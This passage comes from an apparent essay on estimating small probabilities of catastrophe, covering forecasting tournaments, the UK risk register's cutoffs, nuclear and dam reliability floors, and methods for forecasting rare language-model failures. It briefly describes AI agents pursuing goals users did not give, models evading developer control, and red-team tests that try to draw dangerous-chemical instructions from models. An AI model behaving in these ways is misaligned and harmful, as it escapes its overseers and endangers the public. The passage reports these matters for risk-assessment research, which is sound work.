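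The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. A sceptic's very low figure for this century may therefore depend on a forecast of slow AI progress, and superforecasters have recently misjudged the pace of that progress.

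### Taleb, Tetlock and rare events

The Metaculus employee defended forecasting with the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, the site's users put the probability of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. It rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were confidently predicting both outcomes at the time, so these figures were useful. But the question was settled within three months and the probability was never small, so the example doesn't show that people can forecast a 0.1% risk.

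Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events with extreme effects, made a related objection in 2022, when he and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". They accused its researchers of using tournaments to judge how likely extreme losses are, when they should use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that this was never the aim. US intelligence agencies had sponsored the tournaments to help analysts answer political questions that would soon be resolved. The organisers deliberately picked events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly.

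Their illustration shows why alarms are less reliable when threats are rare. The forecasters in it catch half of the real threats and wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones. If half of 10,000 possible threats are real, they raise 2,500 correct alarms and 800 false ones. If only ten are real, they raise five correct alarms and about 1,600 false ones.

Tetlock and colleagues also criticised Taleb's position. Taleb's side accepts that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that identifying those requires judgements of probability. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. This is a strong argument that we need probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone's small probabilities are accurate, and the tournaments that Tetlock and colleagues defend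 had not tested that.

There is some evidence that people can forecast events far ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against events up to 25 years later. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers also left out outcomes with a base rate below 5%, so the study is encouraging about distant events but doesn't show how well people forecast very unlikely ones. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

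### Percentages and odds

How an assessor asks a question can matter more than who answers it. The largest known effect comes from the survey of college graduates mentioned earlier. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the answers of the tournament's superforecasters and specialists.

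The researchers then asked the same group again, this time providing example probabilities and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The examples were that a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and 1 newborn in 10 million becomes US president. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI median was 600,000 times lower than before. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of the two AI medians must be wrong by a factor of about 770 (the square root of 600,000) or more.

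One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or has in mind. titotal points out that this could work in both directions. People associate odds with lotteries and lightning, while everyday percentages are nearly always between 1 and 100. We can't tell from the experiment how much the odds format and the examples each contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament suggested separating them by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others a list of common events as odds.

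When the institute tried removing the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger said that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were just trying to say that, their answers express an attitude rather than a quantity, and an assessor shouldn't put them into a formula.

It is unclear how much of this applies to experts. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among specialists, who already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The commenter agreed but said that even a thousandfold drop would change the estimates greatly. In 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

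Even people who deal with risk professionally can use numbers in surprising ways. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI while putting the chance that it would cause human extinction at 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. Verbal descriptions are no more reliable, since one person may call a risk "negligible" when another would put it at 1%.

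Researchers can improve estimates of small probabilities by testing different ways of asking for them on rare events with known frequencies. They might ask one group about deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators in percentages and another group in odds, and see which is more accurate. Karger described an early study of this kind with a few hundred people, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. It is hard to defend using a method for AI if it fails on events like these, though a method that passes may still fail for AI.

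### Market prices and limits on entries

Prediction markets give traders a reason to be accurate, because they lose money when they are wrong, but this incentive is weak at very low prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI-enabled disaster happens within a year, and it trades at 3 cents. A trader who is certain that the disaster won't happen can put up 97 cents to win 3. The same 97 cents would earn almost 4 cents in a savings account that pays 4%. The trader therefore has no reason to correct the price, and it may stay at 3 cents even if every trader thinks the true risk is close to zero.

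The problem is worse for longer contracts. At 4% interest, a trader who has to hold a contract to the end shouldn't bet against a one-year contract priced below 3.8 cents, or a ten-year contract priced below 32 cents. Platforms can reduce this effect by paying interest on the money at stake, while fees make it worse. For a contract on a global catastrophe, the difficulty of using the winnings also pushes the price down. A low price on such a contract is therefore poor evidence of the exact risk, and could be either too high or too low.

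Interest rates don't distort the forecasts on forecasting websites, but a site may limit what people can enter. If a site accepts nothing below 1%, every user has to forecast like Narayanan and Kapoor's forecaster G. The tournament's median AI specialist and median superforecaster both put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 far below 1%, but they differed by a factor of 200. On that site both would have to enter 1%, and they would appear to agree exactly. Before using a very low forecast, an assessor should check the lowest forecast the site allows.

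### A low figure, a high one or a wide range

Someone who distrusts an estimate of 0.1% may assume that the real risk is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons estimates might be inflated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and mostly leave them aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

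Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to this position since. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives no probabilities of its own and makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. In May 2026, in a newsletter of the same name, they argued that restrictions based on harms that have not yet happened need a stronger justification than other rules, especially where society could protect itself in less restrictive ways.

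That view concerns who has to justify what, and a government could accept it without thinking the risk is low. A reader of the original essay argued that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions, because without an estimate of the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that help if it is high.

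Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Being 99% sure there won't be one would seem arrogant, so the person answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, 700 times lower. We can be very confident that something won't happen without knowing its exact probability.

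Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI. They underestimated how well AI would do on tests and at the Olympiad, but in the laboratory trial described earlier, they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with help from AI models. Multiplying every estimate by the same correction factor would have improved some of these forecasts and worsened others.

The evidence therefore favours a wide range over a single replacement figure, whether higher or lower. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. If you assume that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or not, the chance is 42%, but someone who reads only that figure can't tell that it depends on an assumption about the hidden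 sides.

How wide the range around a probability should be depends on the harm. For a type of fraud with thousands of past cases, it may be narrow. For extinction from AI this century, it has to cover several orders of magnitude, because well-informed people disagree by that much and no test so far has shown whose estimates to trust.

Even when estimates of a risk span a wide range, the expected harm depends on the whole range. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a risk is 0.001% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. The mean is about 0.1%. Using the more likely figure would understate the expected harm about a hundredfold, and using the higher one would overstate it about tenfold. If a precaution is worth taking even at 0.001%, the assessor can recommend it without knowing which figure is right. If it is worth taking only when the risk is above 0.05%, the recommendation depends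 on the 10% weight given to the higher figure, so more evidence about that weight would be most useful.

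## Rules that leave out risks below a set probability

A government can't plan separately for every imaginable disaster, so officials need a rule for deciding which ones to assess, even when estimates of a risk span several orders of magnitude. Britain's rule includes a probability threshold. The Cabinet Office compiles an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a less detailed version, the National Risk Register. Its guidance to officials was confidential until the Covid-19 public inquiry released two editions.

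### One in 20,000 over five years

An edition from about 2016 included hazards (accidents and natural disasters) that had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. A later edition required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance within the next year. If the yearly risk is constant, the two cutoffs are almost the same.

The later edition states its cutoff inconsistently, though. A list of reasons for leaving out a risk gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which should be 0.001%. The writer probably added a percent sign to the decimal form of the probability. The printed percentage equals 1 in 10 million, a cutoff a hundred times too low. The list also applies the cutoff to "the next one to two years" instead of one year. A hazard with a yearly probability of 1 in 150,000 is below the cutoff over one year but above it over two, when its probability is about 1 in 75,000.

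The outcome also depends on how finely officials divide the risks. Suppose software that manages the power grid could fail in five different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000 a year. All five would miss the cutoff if listed separately, but a single entry covering them would have a probability of about 1 in 40,000 and would pass. The guidance reduces this problem by telling officials to merge scenarios with similar consequences. For example, it has one entry for an explosive attack on a crowded place, rather than one for shopping centres and another for streets.

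A hazard also had to be serious enough to challenge central government. The same minimum probability applied to every hazard above that level, whether it would kill a hundred people or a million.

### Intent and capability

Neither edition set a minimum probability for attacks. Officials instead needed credible evidence that potential attackers had the intent and capability to carry one out. The later edition also required that the country be vulnerable to the attack. Around 2016, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre coordinated the evidence on intent and capability, except for cyberattacks, which a separate centre handled.

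This test suits threats that intelligence agencies can observe, but it works less well when AI may soon change what attackers can do. A group that wants to release a virus but can't make one fails the test, however likely it is to learn how. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model gives the group this ability within two years, and a 1% chance that the group then carries out an attack in that time. The combined probability is 1 in 1,000, or 50 times the cutoff for a hazard over two years, but the group would still fail the test until officials had evidence of its new ability.

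The test can also include attacks less likely than the hazards it excludes. For example, a group may have the means and the desire to attack but almost no chance of succeeding because the police are watching it closely.

Harm from an AI that acts against its developers' wishes doesn't clearly fit either category. There may be no human attacker whose intent officials could investigate, but the AI's behaviour may be more like an attack than an equipment failure. If officials treated this harm as a hazard, they would need a probability for it.

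### Too little evidence

The later edition also let officials leave out a risk because there was not enough evidence to assess it. It therefore combined a negligibility cutoff with a reliability test that had no number. Risks that fell short went onto a list called "risks under review", for officials to consider again later. There were five possible reasons, and different kinds of news would justify another look at each:

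| Reason for leaving the risk out | What might bring it back |
|---|---|
| Probability below 1 in 100,000 | A change in the world, or a higher estimate |
| Not enough evidence to assess it | Better evidence, even if it does not show that the risk has grown |
| Impact too small to challenge central government | Signs that it could be more severe |
| Impact similar to that of a more likely risk | Signs that it would need a different response |
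| Description too specific to assess | A broader description |

Keeping a list of these risks is better than deleting them, because someone has to look at them again. But under the rule, anyone who wants to include a hazard must provide evidence that its probability is at least 1 in 100,000. If experts can say only that the probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, officials could reasonably decide that the evidence is insufficient.

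The opposite rule would include a hazard unless there was evidence that its probability fell below the cutoff. Past experience could almost never provide that evidence for a new hazard. By the rule of thumb given earlier, it would take about 300,000 comparable years without the event to show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability was below 1 in 100,000. For an unprecedented harm from AI, neither side is likely to have enough evidence to prove its case, so the choice of rule will probably decide whether the harm is included.

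### The worst case that planners consider

For each risk, officials choose a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this scenario as the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This exclusion is a second cutoff, applied within each risk, and it has no set probability.

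Covid-19 shows how much can depend on the choice of scenario. The 2017 register included new infectious diseases such as coronaviruses and gave them four out of five for likelihood, the same score as pandemic flu. The flu scenario assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms and 20,000 to 750,000 people would die, while the scenario for new diseases assumed several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) notes that Britain had recorded 166,730 Covid deaths by November 2021. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the report, the opening speaker put the toll at some 211,000.

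New diseases easily passed the probability cutoff, so it did not cause this mistake. Officials had a severe pandemic on their list but assumed it would be flu. A 2016 exercise had simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, which is, like Covid, a coronavirus disease, and it raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again with Covid. This weakens the argument that plans for one pandemic would work for another, though the guidance did encourage officials to merge risks with similar consequences.

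The same problem could arise with AI-enabled harms. A register may include cyberattacks, but with a scenario that covers only what human attackers have managed so far. Readers who see the heading might not notice that the worst versions are missing. If damage has a fat tail, those versions could account for most of the expected harm.

### The 2026 register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out in July. It has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Each has a score from one to five for likelihood, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change faster. The same score therefore implies a higher yearly probability for an attack. The last two columns convert the bands to a constant yearly risk:

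| Score | Probability in the period | Yearly, for a hazard | Yearly, for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

The lowest band has no lower limit. If the old cutoff for hazards still applies, the band runs from 0.005% to 0.2%, so planners who see only the score can't distinguish a hazard just above the cutoff from one that is almost 40 times as likely.

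Pandemics now have the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. The scenario involves an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population, so planners no longer assume that a severe pandemic must be flu.

AI has no score of its own on this scale. The UK government classes AI's evolving impact, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning one that does gradual damage over many years. Its *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks under seven themes. BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age* lists the use and capability of AI as one of the four risks in the technology and cybersecurity theme.

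A good argument for this approach is that AI can make many existing risks worse, so a separate entry for "AI" would overlap with cyberattacks, terrorism and infrastructure failures. The UK Government acknowledges in the analysis that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. When departments update an acute risk, they must now provide evidence of how chronic risks affect it. If AI doubles the chance of a damaging cyberattack, the increase should appear in that risk's score.

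However, the score may not change even if the probability doubles. If AI raises the two-year probability of an attack from 6% to 12%, the score remains four, whereas a smaller increase from 4% to 6% would move it from three to four. Someone who wants to know how much AI contributes would need the probabilities behind the scores.

The chronic category also suits gradual damage better than a sudden loss of control over an AI system. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control. But July's guide still describes AI as a chronic risk, and a local planner who uses only the public register won't find a probability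 for loss of control to compare with those for floods or power cuts.

### Applying the British method to AI

An Australian study shows what can happen when assessors give AI threats their own entries. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how 64 experts in AI and governance used the British method to assess five threats to Australia:

- AI agents that are incompetent or make things up
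- agents that pursue goals their users did not give them
- misuse of models that anyone can download and modify
- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks
- developers losing control of a model

The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs) within five years. They gave 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. Even 10% is 2,000 times the British cutoff for a hazard. The article gives no percentages for the other three threats, but it ranks all five above risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport, so the other three are presumably far above the cutoff too.

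These probabilities are high partly because the threshold for harm is low enough that a single expensive cyberattack, costing $20 million, could meet it. The experts estimated severity separately, and thought misuse of dangerous capabilities would cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year if it happened. The British method instead uses the probability of one specified worst case. The study's comparison between loss of control and pandemics is shaky because the 10–20% includes far smaller disasters than the British pandemic scenario.

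The British cutoff could still decide whether the most extreme harms are included. A yearly cutoff of 1 in 100,000 is equivalent to 0.008% over the roughly eight years covered by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts for 2030. The median superforecaster gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.0001%, well below the cutoff, while the median AI specialist gave it 0.02%, two and a half times the cutoff. A government that treated extinction from AI as a hazard would therefore include it if it followed the specialists but not if it followed the superforecasters.

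The superforecasters' median probability for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is 0.01%, only just above the equivalent cutoff, so a slightly more sceptical panel would have put the risk below it.

### Criticism in Parliament

A House of Lords committee examined the system in 2021 and concluded that it was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. The committee pointed out that likelihoods can be uncertain by a factor of at least ten, especially for attacks, and questioned how far planners could trust a chart based on them. Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert who gave evidence, warned that people who focus on likelihood may forget that some very rare events are too damaging to ignore.

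A sharp cutoff is hard to apply when estimates are this uncertain. The mean of a wide range can be above the cutoff while the median is below it, so the guidance would have to specify which to use.

The committee also criticised the two-year period the assessment then used for all risks. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil emergencies secretariat, defended it, arguing that longer forecasts are less certain. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute wanted the assessment to consider a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast its likelihood can change.

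In its response, the UK Government accepted many of the committee's recommendations and said it was already reviewing its assessment method. The register now covers the next five years for hazards, as the guidance from about 2016 did, but only the next two for attacks. The government said it used the shorter period because threats change quickly, but that also supports Vallance's criticism. A group that can't carry out an attack with today's models may find it easy in three years, and a defence such as better screening of DNA orders may take more than two years to put in place.

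Several witnesses wanted planners to pay more attention to consequences. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, a specialist in communicating risk, suggested starting from the damage, because very different events often have similar effects. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether the cause is a storm or an AI-assisted cyberattack. Preparing this way depends less on the estimated probability of each cause, but a government still needs those estimates to choose between ways to prevent an attack.

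In November 2026, another House of Lords committee complained in *Are we ready?* that resilience plans cover one emergency at a time, rather than several that happen together or set each other off. The internal guidance had the same limit. Officials recorded which risks were linked but did not score combinations of them.

If officials scored combinations of risks, they could leave out one that is well above the cutoff by assuming the risks are independent. For example, a major power cut might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and a serious cyberattack on hospitals a probability of 1 in 100. If the two are independent, the chance of both in a year is 1 in 100,000, exactly at the cutoff. If a power cut makes the cyberattack ten times as likely, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. The register's eight linked scenarios cover some of these connections.

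The Hazards Forum (2026), an engineering and safety organisation, told the committee that trying to list every possible cause of a disaster was increasingly futile in such connected systems. It recommended checking whether defences could limit the damage once something had gone wrong, and warned planners not to rely too heavily on the historical record. Williams (2026), summarising the report for the consultancy SAMI in *Are we ready?*, writes that the committee wants the government to include emerging risks in its assessments and adapt its plans as those risks develop, instead of treating them as distant or hypothetical.

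### Nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain

The United States set a cutoff 1,000 times lower than the British one for a proposed underground nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency's standards require the Department of Energy to leave out of its safety assessment any event with a probability below 1 in 100 million a year.

The difference mostly disappears when the cutoffs are compared over the whole period that each assessment covered. The agency's original standards, from 2001, expressed the limit as 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which is the same yearly rate. The British rule of about 2016 allowed officials to ignore hazards below 1 in 20,000 over five years. Over these full periods, the American cutoff was twice as high as the British one.

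A yearly cutoff can also become less strict even if the number stays the same. In 2008, the agency extended its radiation dose limits to cover a million years. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 million a year has a 1% chance of happening over that period.

In 1996, a panel of ten experts estimated the chance that molten rock would reach the store. The mean of their estimates, weighted equally, was about 1.5 in 100 million a year. This was just above the cutoff, so the Department of Energy had to include volcanic activity in its assessment. Much of the 90% range, which ran from roughly 0.05 to 5 in 100 million, was below the cutoff, and the department could have left volcanoes out if it had used a figure from that part of the range.

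The American rules also have a middle category for unlikely events, those with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 a year. The Department of Energy must include these events when it estimates the radiation dose to people nearby, but not when it tests whether the store meets the separate limits for groundwater. The dose estimate multiplies the effect of each event by its probability, so an event just above the cutoff of 1 in 100 million adds little to the result unless its effects are very large.

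The experts could base their estimates on dated volcanic rocks from several million years of eruptions in the region. AI has no comparable record, so the American number would be a poor model for a reliability cutoff on AI-enabled harm.

### Legal cutoffs without a number

Laws on AI can also exclude small risks without giving a probability. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

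The law defines the harm precisely but not how probable it must be. "Foreseeable" could exclude harms that nobody has good reason to expect, somewhat like a reliability cutoff, while "material" could exclude foreseeable harms that are too unlikely to matter, which is closer to a negligibility cutoff. A developer that estimated a 0.05% yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 deaths could not tell from these words whether the attack counted.

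In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company accused of misleading investors over merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is "material" depends on both its probability and its size. If courts read SB 53 the same way, a 0.05% chance of a million deaths could be material even if a 0.05% chance of 51 deaths was not. But *Basic* concerned what investors would want to know, and a court might decide that the word means something different in a safety law.

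A similar question arose in the British negligence case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), after a cricket ball hit a woman on a road outside the ground. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years. The judges accepted that the club could have foreseen such an accident, but held that the risk was small enough for a reasonable person to ignore.

Fifteen years later, in the second *Wagon Mound* case, a ship's crew had let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The chance of a fire was also small, but this time the judges held the ship's operators liable, because the crew could have stopped the leak at no cost and had no good reason to let it continue. The smallest probability that a person must act on therefore depends partly on how easy the harm is to prevent, which a fixed number such as 1 in 100,000 can't reflect.

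The European Union's AI Act uses similar language for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices. Providers of these systems must identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator can apply these words to technology that did not exist when legislators wrote them, and nobody has to defend a precise estimate that the evidence doesn't support. But two companies can look at the same 0.05% risk and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about how small a risk must be before they can ignore it.

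SB 53 leaves much of this choice to developers, which must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Most of those thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

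## Keeping a risk in the assessment without trusting its number

When a risk's probability is poorly known, an assessor can keep the risk in the assessment and replace the number with something the evidence can support. Nuclear regulators, dam engineers and AI researchers have developed ways to do this.

### The lowest figure a regulator will accept

A floor replaces any estimate below a stated level with that level. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies one to software that must act in an emergency, such as a program that shuts down an overheating reactor. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, gives 1 in 10,000 as the lowest probability anyone can justifiably claim that a single computer-based safety system will fail when it has to act.

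ONR reasons that these systems are too complex for the usual methods of assessing reliability. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break down by watching similar pumps wear out. But software fails because of design mistakes, which every copy shares. Testing helps only up to a point. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands, and 30 million to support 1 in 10 million. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini warned in the 1990s that the reliability people require of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve or demonstrate.

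Operators must justify even the 1 in 10,000 figure. ONR expects them to assume that the system fails about three times in ten unless they can justify a lower rate. To do that, they must show that the developers followed good practice throughout, and that an independent team searched the finished system and found no significant faults. ONR says it would consider a figure below 1 in 10,000 if software engineering improved enough to support it.

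Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years, and a supplier claims that its software fails once in 10 million demands. The claim implies one failed shutdown every 100 million years, compared with one every 100,000 years under the floor. An operator who needs a better result has to add a second safety system that works differently. For the most important functions, ONR expects at least one of the systems not to use a computer.

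Setting a minimum failure probability for each system would achieve little if operators could multiply the probabilities for several weak systems to get a much lower one. Four minor control programs that each fail three times in ten would all fail together only 0.8% of the time if they were independent. But one software fault could disable several of them, so ONR doesn't let operators claim a combined failure probability below about 1 in 10 for such programs.

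A floor is a limit on what people may claim, and it can be far from the true failure rate in either direction. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, a system that fails once in 100,000 demands and one that fails once in 10 million are treated the same, so a supplier gets no credit for the better one, and the operator may spend money on the wrong part of the plant. ONR therefore sometimes accepts lower best estimates in the model that compares all the risks at a plant, but not as proof that the software is good enough. Research for ONR has recommended further guidance on modelling digital systems less conservatively.

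An AI company could adopt a similar rule and never assume that a single filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, even if tests show a lower rate. The company would have to choose that number without the nuclear industry's long experience of standards and inspection. Unlike a reactor, a filter would also face attackers who look for requests that get through.

### From zero to an upper bound

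An assessor can also report a range from zero to the highest probability that the evidence allows. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models that answer school mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistakes at an evaluation size of one million, the paper gives its failure rate as between zero and 5.3 in a million. (The 3/n rule would put the upper end at 3 in a million. The paper's figure is higher because it matches a 99% interval.)

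Flood engineers have thought carefully about how far such evidence reaches. A river gauge typically has 50 to 100 years of records, but the engineers who assess a dangerous dam need to know about floods rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year. They fit a curve to the floods on record and extend it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019), from the agency that runs many dams in the western United States, lists how far they can credibly extend it with each kind of data:

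| Data | Typical limit (per year) | Limit in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| River flow at the site | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| River flow across the region | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rainfall across the region | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| River flow and ancient floods at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| River flow and ancient floods across the region | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Several regional data sets combined | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

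Soil and sediment beside the river hold evidence of ancient floods that can reach back 10 to 100 times as far as the gauge record. Beyond that, engineers have nothing to check the curve against. The US Geological Survey's *Flood-frequency estimation for very low annual exceedance probabilities* (2020) warns of large uncertainties when engineers use records from a single site to estimate floods rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year.

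These limits can supply the upper end of a range. Suppose a curve fitted to regional river flow puts the chance that water flows over the top of a dam at 1 in 300,000 a year, but the data support the curve, at best, only as far as the 1-in-1,000 flood. If the dam can hold that flood, the engineer can report a probability between zero and 1 in 1,000. If traces of ancient floods then support the curve as far as the 1-in-40,000 flood, and the dam can hold that flood too, the upper bound falls to 1 in 40,000. Dam engineers often extend the curve past the limit anyway and show how uncertain it is, because they have to decide whether to strengthen the dam.

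Engineers also put an upper limit on the size of a flood. This limit, called the probable maximum flood, is the flood that would result from the worst combination of weather and ground conditions considered reasonably possible at the site. The Bureau of Reclamation tells engineers not to give it a probability. If a fitted curve predicts a larger flood, they can use the probable maximum flood instead. An assessor could similarly cap the possible theft by an AI agent that handles payments at the balance of the accounts it can reach. Setting such caps takes judgement, though, and competent engineers can calculate different maximum floods for the same river.

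The main weakness of an upper bound is that it assumes the future will resemble the past. The bureau acknowledges that this may not hold for floods, since the climate may change. The assumption is much less safe for AI, where a bound based on one model's record may not hold for its successor. Cases with different causes should also be analyzed separately. For floods on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, engineers fit one curve to those from tropical storms and another to those from ordinary storms, then combine the two. An assessor should separate a model's accidental failures from those that attackers provoke, because a thousand uneventful cases with no attacker are very weak evidence about attacks.

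A range can also be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and its yearly probability is between zero and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then at most $10 million a year, so a precaution that costs $20 million a year is not worth buying, but one that costs $1 million a year may or may not be.

### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Language model failures, unlike most rare disasters, can be studied by running many cheap trials. Models also need very low failure rates. A model that fails once in a million queries and answers a million queries a day will fail once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one failure on a given day. Developers would like to forecast such failures from tests with only a few thousand queries.

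In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model's answers to the same query vary, so every query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the tester sees a harmless one. The forecaster estimates this probability p for each test query, converts it to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. When the forecaster plots these scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, the points often lie close to a straight line. The forecaster extends the line to estimate the score of the worst query among the far larger number that users will send.

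For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have at least a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.1% chance. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when the queries became ten times rarer. A straight line on the graph means the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold step. The next exponents are −2.25 and −1.69, so the forecast is 0.56% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries and 2.1% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

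In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues tried to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. These large misses involved very small probabilities, and the average errors were below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and overestimating is the safer bias.

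The method can do much worse when users send something that the test queries did not include. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these rare ones, no way of drawing the line will help. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

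One proposal is to change the model rather than the forecast, by training it so that its rare failures continue the pattern of its common ones. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. The improvement was much smaller for toxic prompts.

#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct method for failures common enough to observe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with earlier models and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replies as their forecast. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real conversations after release.

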